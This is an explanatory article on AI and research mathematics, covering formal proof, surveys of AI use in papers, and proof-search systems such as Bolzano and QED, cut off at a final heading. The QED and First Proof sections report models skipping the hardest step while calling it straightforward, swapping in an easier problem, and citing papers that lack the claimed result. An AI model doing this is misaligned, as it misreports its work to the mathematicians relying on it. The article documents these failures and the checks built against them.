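# How AI tools change the work of research mathematicians: outlines, shorter proofs and the value of knowing that a result is true

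## What do mathematicians want from a proof?

Mathematicians settle questions with proofs, which are arguments that start from accepted statements and reach a conclusion by steps that allow no exception. Since 2025, a growing number of mathematicians have worked on proofs with language models, AI systems that are trained on text and can write mathematical arguments and code. Some of the resulting proofs are short and contain a step that experts had missed. Others are so long that only a computer has checked them. The value of either kind depends on what a proof is for, and mathematicians disagreed about that long before language models existed.

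### One theorem, two proofs

Add up the odd numbers from the beginning: 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. Every total so far is a perfect square. Someone who guesses that this always happens has a *conjecture*, a precise statement that people believe or propose but that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Here it says that the first n odd numbers add up to n². Checking a million cases would not settle it, since the next case might fail. A proof would, and would turn the conjecture into a *theorem*. (If the proof leans on some other conjecture that is still open, the result is only a *conditional theorem*, which holds if that conjecture does.)

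The textbook proof that the first n odd numbers add up to n² uses induction. The plan is to show that the statement holds for n = 1, and that whenever it holds for one number it also holds for the next, so that it holds for all of them. A plan like this, which names the main steps without proving them, is an *outline*. The first step is true because the sum for n = 1 is 1, which is 1². For the second step, if the first k odd numbers add up to k², then adding the next odd number, 2k + 1, gives k² + 2k + 1. This equals (k + 1)², so the statement holds for k + 1.

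The other proof is a picture. Fill a four-by-four square with digits, one digit to a layer:

```
1 2 3 4
2 2 3 4
3 3 3 4
4 4 4 4
```

There is one 1, three 2s, five 3s and seven 4s. These odd numbers count the cells in the L-shaped borders that turn each square into the next. The pattern holds at any size, because enlarging a k-by-k square takes k cells down the side, k along the bottom and one in the corner, which makes 2k + 1, the next odd number. That count is a *lemma*, an intermediate claim proved on the way to a larger theorem.

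Both proofs give complete certainty and use the same algebra. But the induction only works if you already have the formula n², and the calculation doesn't show where the formula came from. Someone could have discovered the theorem by drawing nested squares, and could then extend the idea to cubes. The layers of a growing cube contain 1, 7, 19 and 37 cells, so the running totals of those numbers must be cubes.

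### What a language model writes and what Lean checks

A language model writes a proof one fragment at a time, computing each fragment from the request and the text it has written so far. Current models write out a long stretch of working before they answer. Jeremy Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, traces this to around 2022, when researchers found that models did far better on mathematical problems when prompted to work step by step. Developers have since trained models to do this unprompted, partly by trial and error on problems where a computer can check the result. The finished proof can still be wrong. Tanya Klowden and Terence Tao (2026), in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, describe model-written mathematics that looks flawless but contains blunders no trained mathematician would make, such as the claim that all odd numbers are prime. They add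 that the same systems sometimes answer hard problems more accurately than experts do. Somebody still has to read the proof with suspicion or check it another way.

A *formal proof* is the other way. Someone, or some model, writes the argument in a programming language so precise that a computer can check every step. Lean is the most widely used language for this, and also the name of the program that does the checking. Translating ordinary mathematical prose into such a language is *formalization*. Nobody has to start from nothing, because Lean's users maintain Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that they have already formalized, and a new proof can cite it much as a paper cites a textbook. With Mathlib loaded, the theorem about odd numbers looks like this:

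```
theorem sum_odd (n : ℕ) :
    ∑ i ∈ Finset.range n, (2 * i + 1) = n ^ 2 := by
  induction n with
  | zero => simp
  | succ k ih => rw [Finset.sum_range_succ, ih]; ring
```

The first two lines state the theorem and the rest proves it by induction, using `ring` for the algebra. A reader who trusts Lean needs to check only the statement. Translating research mathematics into Lean is slow. In March 2026, Klowden and Tao estimated that it takes five to ten times as much effort as writing the ordinary proof. Language models increasingly do the translating.

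### Two proofs by computer

The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions sharing a border have different colours. Francis Guthrie proposed it in 1852, and Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 with an error that nobody spotted for ten years. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976. If any map needed five colours, there would be one with the fewest regions. Appel and Haken listed 1,834 small arrangements of regions and showed that this minimal map would have to contain at least one of them. They also showed that a map containing one of these arrangements cannot be minimal, because you can shrink the map at that spot, colour the smaller map with four colours, and use that colouring to get one for the original. So no map needs five colours. But according to Georges Gonthier, in *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour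 Theorem*, the checking covered a billion cases and no person could do it by hand.

Gonthier separates two complaints about the proof. Many mathematicians had expected such a simple statement to have a proof that explained it, but they got low-level code for an IBM mainframe. Others doubted that the proof was right, because programs have bugs and the roughly 10,000 cases that people had checked by hand turned out to contain small errors.

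Later work removed the doubt. Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas published a simpler computer proof in the 1990s, and in 2005 Gonthier completed a formal proof in Coq, a system of the same kind as Lean. A sceptic needs to read only a couple of hundred of its roughly 60,000 lines, those that define the terms and state the theorem. The complaint about explanation was harder to answer. After helping to produce the simpler proof, Thomas wrote in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* (1998) that the theorem was "not yet fully understood". Formalization helped somewhat. Gonthier reports in *Formal Proof* (2008) that spelling out every step exposed symmetries and simplifications, including an apparently new way to define which maps can lie flat in the plane.

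The proof of the Kepler conjecture was held up for a different reason, because nobody could finish checking it. In 1611 Johannes Kepler asserted that equal balls cannot be packed more densely than in a grocer's pyramid of oranges, which fills about 74% of space. Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998. It reduced the problem to a finite list of possible counterexamples and used computer calculations to eliminate them. The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees. Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, recalls that the review went on for years until the exhausted referees quit. They had found no errors and said they were 99% certain, but they could not vouch for all of the computer work. The *Annals* published an article on the part of the proof done by hand in 2005, and another journal published the full proof in 2006, still without complete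 certification from the referees. Some mathematicians disliked this proof too, because it gave no insight.

Frustrated, Hales set out to bypass referees with a formal proof. The project took until 2014 and required about half a million lines of code and an estimated 20 work years. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*, explain that the result deserves more trust than a referee's report because every deduction in their main system, HOL Light, has to pass through a core program of a few hundred lines, which specialists have examined closely. The team rewrote the proof as they went and corrected hundreds of small errors, so they do not say that the 1998 version was free of mistakes. They also checked one part, the classification of possible counterexamples, in a separate system and translated the statement into HOL Light by hand, a step Hales calls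 the weakest link in the project.

### Knowing that and understanding why

In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), the geometer William Thurston argued that the controversy over the four-colour theorem had little to do with doubt. He thought people wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem is true. Mathematicians have no quota of theorems to meet, he argued, and the measure of their success is whether their work helps people understand mathematics and think about it more clearly. He compared treating theorems as the goal to a computer novice printing out the first 10,000 primes, only to find that the list wasn't really what they wanted.

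Thurston's best evidence comes from his own career. Early on, he proved a run of dramatic theorems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers, and wrote them up in the usual dense style. Within a couple of years people were leaving the field, and mathematicians were advising one another to stay out because Thurston was "cleaning it out". He did not think the subject was exhausted. He had assumed that his colleagues wanted answers, but they also wanted to understand the subject for themselves and to have theorems of their own to prove. When he later turned to three-dimensional spaces, he tried to pass on his ways of thinking and mailed notes to a list that grew to about 1,200 people. This is his own recollection, and people may have left the field for other reasons. Still, the theorems were correct and important, and by his account fewer people ended up working on the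 subject.

Thurston's essay was a reply to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticised speculative mathematics and used his own work as an example. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that readers often forget this context. In their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn praised his reply but thought it had avoided what they saw as the main issues, honest labelling of what an author has proved and a reliable written record. They had a point, since an insight into a false theorem is not worth much. Thurston also does not speak for the whole profession. Gila Hanna and Brendan Larvor, in *As Thurston Says*, object to drawing general conclusions from isolated quotations by famous mathematicians, and review evidence that mathematicians' opinions about their practice vary and are unstable.

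Thurston never defined understanding. Avigad, who works on formal proof at Carnegie Mellon University, offers a working definition: mathematical understanding is whatever we value in definitions, proofs and theories beyond knowing that some statements are true. On its own this is close to a placeholder, but one of Avigad's examples gives it content. Both 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2² are sums of two squares, and so is their product, 65 = 4² + 7². The same holds for any two such numbers, and one line of school algebra proves it:

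(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

A reader can confirm this by multiplying it out and still not know why it is true. Another proof uses the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i² = −1. The norm of a + bi is a² + b², and a short lemma shows that the norm of a product is the product of the norms. So if two numbers are both sums of two squares, they are both norms, and their product is also a norm and therefore a sum of two squares. This proof takes more preparation, but it shows where the odd-looking formula comes from, since multiplying a + bi by c + di gives (ac − bd) + (ad + bc)i. The reader also learns a tool that number theorists use constantly.

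Avigad then argues that understanding consists of abilities. A teacher who is asked what it means for a student to understand a subject will list things the student can do. This suggests a practical test for any proof, whether a person or a machine produced it, which is what people can do after studying it that they could not do before. Computer proofs do not necessarily fail this test. Hales and colleagues note that one inequality from the rewritten proof of the Kepler conjecture was later used to settle two other open problems in geometry. Avigad means this account of understanding to cover students, research communities and neural networks, whereas Thurston cared specifically about people.

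Passing the test usually takes work after the proof is finished. Other mathematicians have to understand the argument, explain it and use its ideas, a process called *digestion*. Tao calls its last stage *canonicalization*, when a result gets its best proof and enters the standard theory.

As of December 2026, language models can do much more than solve exercises. In July 2025 several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students in which every problem has a known answer. In February 2026 a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to use AI models on ten research-level questions, chosen so that the answers were unlikely to be in the training data. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* reports that the models solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help. In March Klowden and Tao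 still judged that deep conjectures were out of reach for an AI working alone. That judgement was out of date by November, when a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a question about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

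## How many mathematicians use language models, and for what?

The simplest way to find out would be to survey a random sample of mathematicians, but nobody had done so by late October 2026. Hagen (2026), in *Informal questionnaire for researchers*, invited mathematicians to write about AI at any length, but stressed that this was not a rigorous survey and hoped that somebody else would soon run one. For now, the best numbers come from papers. Mathematicians usually post a new paper on arXiv, a free public website, before any journal has reviewed it, and during 2026 many began including a sentence or two about their use of AI.

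### Counting acknowledgments

The share of math preprints that acknowledged AI use rose from 4% in April to 25% in August, with 6% crediting AI with a substantial contribution to the research. These figures come from *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, a data note by Abrishami that the research group Epoch AI published in September 2026.

Jin, Ke and Sui (2026) found nearly the same total in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*. They collected all 32,944 papers posted between 1 March and 20 August that listed mathematics among their subjects. They then gave the text of each to a language model, with a questionnaire on whether the authors said they had used AI and for which of eight kinds of task. The model had to support each answer with a direct quotation from the paper. It only had to find and sort what authors had written about their methods, not judge any mathematics. By this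 count, 3,575 papers disclosed some use of AI, and the monthly share rose from 4.75% in March to 24.14% in the first twenty days of August. Volunteers are still checking a sample by hand, so the model's error rate is not yet known.

The two counts differ on how much of this use involves the mathematics itself. Jin and colleagues call a use substantive if the authors report any AI help with constructing proofs, formulating problems, formalizing and verifying arguments, or other research work. By that definition, the August share was 14%, more than double Abrishami's 6%. Because a yes-or-no question counts a repaired gap in one lemma the same as a complete proof, the 6% figure is probably the better guide to how often AI did a large part of the work, and the 14% figure to how often it did any.

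For *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (2026), Hendrik De Bie, a professor at Ghent University, checked by hand every new arXiv paper in classical analysis and representation theory from 14 to 18 September and noted any statement about AI. De Bie then wrote to each paper's authors, about 300 people in total, asking them to add a statement or suggesting improvements to the one they had.

| Statement in the paper | Classical analysis | Representation theory | Both |
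|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 43 | 85 (56%) |
| No AI used | 2 | 4 | 6 (4%) |
| AI used, but not for mathematics | 4 | 4 | 8 (5%) |
| AI used for mathematics | 28 | 25 | 53 (35%) |

Of the 152 papers, 61 (about 40%) disclosed AI use, and in 53 of those (35% of the total) the authors had used it for the mathematics. The disclosure rate is much higher than in the larger counts, although neither category is known for heavy use. Between March and August, Jin and colleagues found disclosures in 13% of papers in classical analysis and 10% in representation theory, against 11% for mathematics as a whole. Growth probably explains most of the difference, since Jin and colleagues' monthly figure was rising steeply when their count ended. But De Bie also included papers cross-listed from other fields, and a person who opens every paper may catch statements that an automatic search misses. One week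 in two categories is also a small sample, and chance could move the 35% by seven or eight points.

De Bie had received 33 replies when the results were posted. Several authors promised to add a statement in their first revision. One said that AI had found a connection they had not noticed between their doctoral thesis and another of their papers. Some refused to say which model they had used, and some replies were AI-generated.

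These figures are shares of papers, which can differ from the share of mathematicians who use models. One of a paper's four authors may have used a model while the others did not, and people who use AI heavily may post more papers. Jin and colleagues found 2,764 authors on the 1,712 papers with substantive use. About 84% of these authors appeared on only one such paper, while the most prolific appeared on 20.

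### From grammar to whole proofs

Jin and colleagues' eight categories give the best available breakdown by task. The percentages in the table below are shares of the papers that disclosed AI use in that month, and one paper can count under several tasks.

| Task | Papers, March to August | March | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language and formatting | 2,108 | 66% | 59% |
| Code and computation | 1,229 | 39% | 31% |
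| Proof construction | 1,225 | 20% | 41% |
| Literature and references | 524 | 13% | 18% |
| Formalization and verification | 427 | 9% | 15% |
| Other research assistance | 289 | 6% | 11% |
| Other non-mathematical help | 259 | 10% | 7% |
| Problem formulation | 146 | 3% | 4% |

In every month, the most common use that authors reported was polishing prose. Among the large categories, help with proofs grew fastest. It was reported in 50 papers in March, about 1% of all mathematics papers posted, and in 445 papers in the first twenty days of August, about 10%. Very few authors said that a model had helped them decide what to work on.

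The category "proof construction" covers everything from a lemma to an entire theorem, so the table doesn't show how often models prove whole results, but the open problems these papers address give a rough idea. Among the papers with substantive AI use, Jin and colleagues found 717 records of a named open problem or conjecture. In 510 of these, the authors described the problem as fully settled, 329 by a proof and 181 by a refutation. Jin and colleagues warn that these are the authors' own descriptions and that some of the papers may contain errors or repeat earlier work. Even if many of these claims are wrong, whole proofs had become an ordinary use of AI by summer 2026, though still much rarer than fixing a paper's English.

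The ranking of uses was different in interviews. *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, an article in Understanding AI, draws on interviews with more than 20 mathematicians at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia in July 2026. The use they mentioned most was learning techniques from unfamiliar parts of the literature. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis, said that borrowing a tool from another field used to mean reading a 500-page textbook without knowing whether it would help. Now Neckrasov uses a model to find the few results that matter and reads those. Alonso Castillo-Ramirez had used ChatGPT to construct a cellular automaton (a grid of cells that all update by one fixed rule) with certain special properties. Castillo-Ramirez thought this example would have been very hard to find even with a computer program,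 but it was one piece of a larger project.

Neckrasov was the heaviest user the reporter met, paying $200 a month for OpenAI's coding agent Codex and using it to search the literature, fill gaps in proofs and review drafts. Neckrasov still decides what a project is about and which methods it should use, then tells the model which papers to read and which approach to follow. People who agree to discuss AI with a journalist at a congress are not a random sample either, but they have no reason to rank literature search above proofs unless that is their view. It is more likely that the mismatch arises because few people think a search needs acknowledging.

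Tim Gehrunger, a postdoc at ETH Zurich, writes in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) that many colleagues now run their drafts through a model before posting them, and that this sometimes catches serious mistakes. Some indirect evidence suggests that the habit has spread. Gehrunger and four co-authors had a model, GPT-6.1 Sol, look for counterexamples to the main theorems of arXiv papers. It reported major errors in about 6% of 656 papers from January 2025 to July 2026, but in only 1.5% of 137 papers from August and September. That 1.5% is two papers, so the drop could be partly luck. The share of papers in which the model found no counterexample of any kind rose from 36% to 61%, which is less likely to be luck. Gehrunger favors the explanation that authors had already run the same sort of check and fixed what it found, but also suggests that newer papers may contain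 more AI-written arguments and that models may be worse at finding the errors in those.

### What OpenAI saw in its own logs

A company that runs a language model can see uses that people never mention in print. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. All three work for OpenAI or are paid by it, and the scientists they studied had signed up for the plan, so were presumably already keen on the tool. The sample covers seven fields, including mathematics, biology and engineering, and the figures below pool all seven.

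Reading and learning made up 28% of the average scientist's messages, and writing and communication made up 27%, according to *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. These figures fit the interviews in Philadelphia better than they fit the acknowledgments. Scientists asked for a clarification, a check or a revision after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when the request called for more expertise.

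The study is most useful on ideas, about which acknowledgments give little information. OpenAI's public summary, *Science at the Frontier*, reports that 68% of the scientists used ChatGPT to develop research ideas, though the threshold was low, at three relevant messages over the whole study period. According to 智东西, scientists asked the model to refine an idea they already had in 36% of the messages about ideas, gave it a specific problem to help with in 35%, and asked it to propose the research question in only 23%. So most of these scientists were working roughly as Neckrasov does. To protect privacy, OpenAI sorted the messages with an automatic tool and nobody on the team read them, so nobody could check the sorting against the messages.

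The researchers also surveyed 251 of the scientists, who estimated that AI let them work almost twice as fast. These are guesses by enthusiasts about their own productivity, so they are weak support for accounts by individual mathematicians, such as Aaron Pixton's, of the time that models have saved them. 许 (2026), in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, quotes Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, who says that people judge their own productivity badly and AI enthusiasts judge it worse. About 45% of those surveyed said that the answers were less valuable because of the time spent checking or correcting them.

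Google ran a similar exercise with its own model, Gemini, and also surveyed more than 600 scientists. Nearly half said they used some form of AI every day (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, *AI in Science*, 2026). If mathematicians resemble other scientists in this respect, the share who regularly use language models is well above the 25% of August papers that acknowledged using them.

### Why acknowledgments undercount use

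More than half of the papers De Bie opened contained no statement about AI use, and their authors may have used no AI or used it without saying so. If every statement was honest, AI use in those two categories was between 40% and 96%. The 67 papers with a statement, 61 of which reported some use, are not a reliable guide to the rest, because an author who used no AI has little reason to write one. De Bie thinks the true share is probably higher than the disclosed one, and it is hard to see how it could be lower.

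Some mathematicians who use AI deliberately leave it out of their papers. *The Disclosure Tax*, an essay from the mathematics department at Washington University in St. Louis, describes colleagues who use AI every day and recommend it to others but hesitate to mention it in a paper. According to the essay, disclosing AI use earns an author nothing, while a hostile referee might hold it against them and a reader might take "AI helped with the details" to mean that AI had the idea. Concern about errors has little to do with it. All authors would be better off if everyone disclosed, because disclosure would then be as unremarkable as a software citation, but each would rather someone else went first. The essay offers no data, but it suggests that the unreported uses are mainly help with the strategy of a proof, which authors worry about admitting. Admitting to help with typesetting or a literature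 search carries almost no risk to a reputation, and readers may already expect it.

Disclosure rules have not fixed this so far. SODA 2027, a leading conference on algorithms, required authors to disclose AI use. William Kretschmer, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who served on the committee that selects its papers, reports in *On AI Disclosures* (2026) that the rule was too vague to be useful, that authors who broke it were rarely disciplined, and that few well-meaning authors gave enough detail to be of any value. At least 12 of the 42 submissions assigned to him struck him as low-quality and heavily AI-written. One group of authors admitted in its reply to the reviewers that it had never read its own submission.

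The rise from 4% to 25% is hard to interpret because disclosure customs are also changing. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) called on mathematicians to disclose their tools. The publisher Springer has told the board of a journal that De Bie helps to edit that it will require AI statements with all new submissions by the end of the year. Some authors counted in the August figure may already have been using models in March without disclosing it. However, the share of disclosing papers that reported help with proofs doubled, which is a reason to think that use also grew. If only the custom had changed, most of the new disclosures should have been of minor uses, such as grammar checks. This evidence is not conclusive, because authors who once kept quiet about help with proofs may have become more willing to disclose it.

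### Looking for AI in the prose

Authors rarely disclose that they used language models, but their word choice can reveal it. Language models overuse certain words and phrases, so a jump in those words after 2022 is a sign of machine-assisted writing. *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?* (telescoper, 2026), a blog post by a journal editor, discusses a paper that applied this method to astronomy and estimated that over half of recent papers had AI help, of which only a tiny fraction declared it. Counting the words is easy, but it is hard to know how often astronomers would be using them today if language models did not exist. Nobody has been able to observe that since November 2022, so researchers have to estimate it with a statistical model, and the result depends on which one they choose.

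Other researchers train software to score whole texts. One such project, unslop (2026), ran its own detector on 12,750 arXiv papers. At a threshold chosen to flag only 0.4% of papers from 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT, it flagged 65% of computer science papers and 0.7% of mathematics papers from the twelve months to July 2026.

The figure for mathematics is almost certainly too low, and unslop's makers say it is weak evidence. Little prose is left once the software has removed the equations and references from a mathematics paper, and that prose does not resemble the scientific English they trained the detector on. In the acknowledgments of about 5% of the papers that Jin and colleagues collected from March to July, the authors said that AI had helped with language or formatting. Light editing may not trigger the detector, and the two periods only partly overlap, but the gap between its figure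 and 5% is hard to explain unless it is missing a good deal.

Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would show only who wrote the sentences, while for most purposes the useful measure is how much AI contributed to the mathematics. The detector would miss a mathematician who gets the key lemma from a model and writes it up in their own words, and it might count someone as a heavy user who proves everything unaided and then has a model smooth the English.

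### Which fields use it most

Judging by acknowledgments, mathematics does not appear to lag behind biology in using AI. Abrishami found in *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools* that 17% of biology preprints acknowledge a language model. The figure for mathematics in August was 25%, but it covers AI of any kind.

Substantive use varies widely between branches of mathematics. Jin and colleagues found the highest rate in metric geometry, the study of distances and shapes, at 13%, though that is only 40 papers. Combinatorics, which deals with counting and arranging finite collections of objects, came next at 12%. It is a far bigger field and supplied 397 of the 1,712 papers with substantive use, almost a quarter. Number theory followed at 8%. The rate was about 2% in numerical analysis and in partial differential equations, two of the largest fields.

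Jin and colleagues suggest that current models may be better at the reasoning combinatorics needs, or that combinatorialists may be quicker to adopt AI or more willing to say they use it. Their data cannot separate these explanations. The supply of suitable problems may matter too. The combinatorialist and number theorist Paul Erdős left behind many short, precisely stated questions, which Thomas Bloom collects in an online database. Anyone can copy one into a model without first explaining a research programme. Of the 50 oldest problems that authors reported settling with substantive AI help, 14 are explicitly connected with Erdős.

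## How do models help with outlines and intermediate claims?

A mathematician who keeps control of a project, as Neckrasov does, can use a model at many points before there is a proof. The usual process is to state the problem so that it makes sense on its own, ask the model for strategies, break a promising one into lemmas, look for counterexamples to each lemma, prove the lemmas that survive, and put the pieces back together. The result usually has a gap or an error, and the mathematician goes back to the step that caused it.

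### From a question to a list of lemmas

Writing down the problem takes longer than expected because a researcher deep in a project relies on notation and assumptions that the model hasn't been given. *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti et al., 2026) advises researchers to include their notes and failed approaches with the question, and to let the model ask for clarification before it starts. *Use of AI in mathematical research* (Etingof, 2026), a guide for students, suggests having a cheaper model repeat the question back before paying an expensive one to answer it.

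It is easy to leave out context that a claim depends on. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) tested models on conjectures from recent papers. They first tried to extract the context each conjecture needed by using a model, but even after they had improved its instructions several times, a second model still often judged the result incomplete. Some of the missing assumptions were in the source paper's introduction, while others were nowhere in the paper because people in the field take them for granted.

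Etingof recommends getting strategies by giving the model your own ideas and asking which is most promising and what else might work. A strategy then has to become a list of lemmas, each precise enough that a counterexample could disprove it. "Show that the function grows slowly" is too vague for that, so the lemma has to specify how slowly the function grows and under what conditions.

*Thinking Like a Mathematician* (2026) warns that a model can produce a correct proof in every round and still make no progress on the original problem. The workflow it describes therefore requires an explanation of how proving a lemma would advance the main proof before anyone works on it. In one project, this led the researchers to stop repairing a troublesome step and return to the original question. They found that two mathematical models only had to agree on the leading term of a certain average, a weaker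 requirement than the one they had been trying to meet.

Jenne and colleagues have some evidence that the number of lemmas a model proves is a poor measure of progress. When a model failed to settle a conjecture, its answer typically still contained between five and eight statements with proofs and seemed close to succeeding. Yet the number of proved statements did not predict whether the next attempt would succeed. The partial work was still sometimes useful, since 7 of the 11 proofs that appeared only on the third attempt built on the earlier attempts.

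### Trying to break a lemma first

It makes sense to look for a counterexample before a proof, because time spent trying to prove a false lemma is wasted and a counterexample is often short and easy to check. *Entropic rates from eigenfunction structure for ×2×3* (2026) states that its authors' most important use of Claude was ruling out their own incorrect ideas faster. Andrew Sutherland, who contributed several passages to Etingof's guide, thinks AI is often better at disproving conjectures than at proving them.

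The results of Jenne and colleagues also support this. They drew one conjecture at random from each of 200 recent papers and had GPT models attempt each one up to three times, using a stronger model each time. The models proposed counterexamples to 70 conjectures and proofs of 55, and left 75 unresolved. The median attempt cost between $0.41 and $1.71. A fresh copy of the same model reviewed each answer and accepted 84%, but no experts checked the results, so the proposed proofs and counterexamples can't be counted as solved problems.

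Of the counterexamples from the first two attempts that passed review, about 60% were objects that a specialist would try straight away. One was the trivial group, which has a single element. According to the reviewing model, it was plausible in many cases that whoever posed the conjecture had meant to exclude the example but had not said so. The 70 counterexamples are therefore weak evidence that models can overturn serious conjectures. But finding a missing assumption for about a dollar is worthwhile for someone testing their own lemma, because the proof would have needed that assumption anyway.

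### A false conjecture and its replacement

In *Bolzano*, Balko, Grebík and colleagues (2026) report results on eight problems they worked on with a system of the same name. In each round, several models work on a problem in parallel. Another model then checks their output and selects what to add to a shared file of notes and proofs, which all the models read in the next round.

The problem comes from a 2020 Czech workshop. Several functions each give every object in a collection a label, and no object gets the same label from two functions. The aim is to sort the objects into groups so that, within any group, no two functions ever use the same label. A label is *rare* for a function if the function gives it to at most n objects. The conjecture was that if every label is rare for at least one function, then 2n + 1 groups are enough. Mathematicians already knew this for two functions.

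The problem can be restated as colouring a graph. Each object is a point, and two points are connected if one function gives the first object the same label that a different function gives the second. Connected objects cannot share a group, and any group with no connections between its members is allowed. So sorting the objects is the same as colouring the points so that connected points get different colours, and the question is how many colours this *conflict graph* needs.

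Bolzano's first contribution was to notice that, with three functions, a useless one can satisfy the assumption by itself. Let the objects be all pairs of whole numbers (i, j) with i smaller than j and neither above 9. The first function labels each pair with i, the second with j, and the third always with 0:

| Object | First function | Second function | Third function |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
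| (2, 5) | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| (4, 9) | 4 | 9 | 0 |

The third function never uses the labels 1 to 9, and the first never uses 0, so every label is rare for some function, whatever n is. But the third function causes no conflicts, and the assumption does not limit the other two, which do. Two pairs conflict whenever one ends in the number that the other begins with, as (1, 2) and (2, 5) do.

Under the conjecture, three colours would be enough when n = 1, but this graph needs at least four. In any correct colouring, each number j has a list of the colours used on pairs that end in j. If k is larger than j, the colour of the pair (j, k) is on k's list. It cannot be on j's list, because then some pair (i, j) would have the same colour as (j, k), and those two pairs conflict. So all nine numbers have different lists. Three colours allow only 2³ = 8 different lists, so a fourth colour is needed. The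 number of colours needed grows without limit as larger numbers are allowed.

Bolzano also suggested a better assumption, that for every label and *every two* functions, the label is rare for at least one of the two. Adding a useless third function can no longer make the assumption hold when the other two violate it. Under this assumption, 2nk(k − 1) + 1 groups are enough for k functions.

The proof puts an arrow on every connection. If x and y conflict, one function gives x some label and another function gives y the same label. By the new assumption, the label is rare for at least one of these functions. The arrow points away from the object that this function labels. At most d = nk(k − 1) arrows arrive at any object y, because there are k(k − 1) ways to choose the function that labels the other object and the function that labels y, and each choice allows at most n objects at the other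 end.

Each connection has one arrowhead, so any set of points has at most d times as many connections as points, and some point in the set must have at most 2d neighbours within it. We remove that point, find another like it among the rest, and repeat until none are left. Then we put the points back in reverse order, colouring each as it returns. A returning point has at most 2d neighbours already in place, so one of 2d + 1 colours is always free.

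Combinatorialists already know the graph in the counterexample well, and the colouring argument is standard. For two functions, the new assumption is the same as the old one, and the theorem gives 4n + 1 groups, although 2n + 1 were already known to be enough. Balko and colleagues therefore rate the result as a minor novelty. Bolzano's useful contribution was finding which assumption the argument needed. It did this without help, although a person chose the problem and an expert checked the proof.

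In the other seven cases, too, Balko and colleagues found Bolzano most useful for finding counterexamples, building constructions and extending a known case. For a problem in cryptography, they gave it a simplified proof covering one evaluation point, and in six rounds it produced a proof for many points. It was less dependable at choosing a strategy. For a question in complexity theory, it invented the search task that settles the question, but its first proof had flaws. A human expert told it to replace its case-by-case analysis with a probabilistic argument, and after four more rounds it produced a nearly complete proof.

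Balko and colleagues judge that six of the eight results are publishable research and that Bolzano produced five of the eight essentially on its own. The second judgment is generous for at least one of those five, a theorem in game theory, because a researcher had pointed out the direction of the proof. Balko and colleagues also selected these eight problems for the paper and do not say how many others Bolzano failed on.

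### Skipping the hardest step

In *QED*, An, Ye and colleagues (2026) asked specialists for research projects with no known solution and ran their own system, QED, on all 18 they received. It solved five: two in probability and one each in algebraic geometry, fluid equations and inverse problems. The specialists judged all five solutions correct and original, and compared three of them to work in established specialist journals. The successful runs cost between about $50 and $1,000 each.

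Two of the five need a qualification. In the algebraic geometry project, the specialist had already found a proof but not released it, and QED found a different one. In the inverse problems project, QED's first solution was a degenerate case that the specialists had forgotten to exclude, and they had to tighten the problem before QED produced the answer they wanted. The 13 failures are weak evidence of how QED handles ordinary lemmas, because many of them were on famous open problems. QED ran on models from the first half of 2026, so newer ones would probably do better.

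An and colleagues built QED around seven failures that they had seen in models working on research-level proofs:

| Failure | What QED does about it |
|---|---|
| A model checks its own proof and accepts its own mistakes | Separate sessions write and check the proof |
| It invents or misstates the theorems it cites | The checker looks up each citation and compares the wording |
| It proves easy steps in detail and skips the hardest one | The prover must mark every difficult new step and give full detail there |
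| It abandons its plan when a step gets difficult | One session plans and another writes the proof |
| A checker with too many jobs misses serious errors | One checker handles structure and citations, another the reasoning |
| It changes the problem into an easier one | The checker compares the proved statement with the original word by word |
| A single model has blind spots | Several models can work in parallel |

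Skipping the hardest step is the failure most likely to mislead someone working from an outline. A model often identifies what it has to prove, calls it clear or straightforward, and then spends a page on something routine. An and colleagues saw this when they removed the marking rule from QED and reran the two probability problems. Each problem needed an upper and a lower bound, and the prover worked out the easier lower bound but only sketched the upper one. They also gave each problem directly to GPT-5.5 Pro five times, and all ten answers left out essential steps.

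*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava et al., 2026) gave ten new research problems to four AI systems and had experts grade the answers without knowing which system had written them. At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems, and the best system, described in *ProofCouncil* (2026), passed on six. But referees repeatedly reported that the answers treated routine parts meticulously and glossed over the most difficult ones, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments" or to papers that did not contain the claimed result. So it makes sense to start reading a machine-written outline at the lemma that looks hardest, especially if its proof is short.

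QED's other important rule is that if a lemma fails but the plan is sound, the system tries the proof again. If the plan has a gap, it changes the plan. It starts over only if the whole approach looks hopeless. Without this rule, the prover kept changing strategy and never developed one far enough. It wrote at most 10 pages on the two probability problems, whereas the proofs the specialist accepted were 20 and 15 pages long.

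### Why good lemmas can add up to a bad proof

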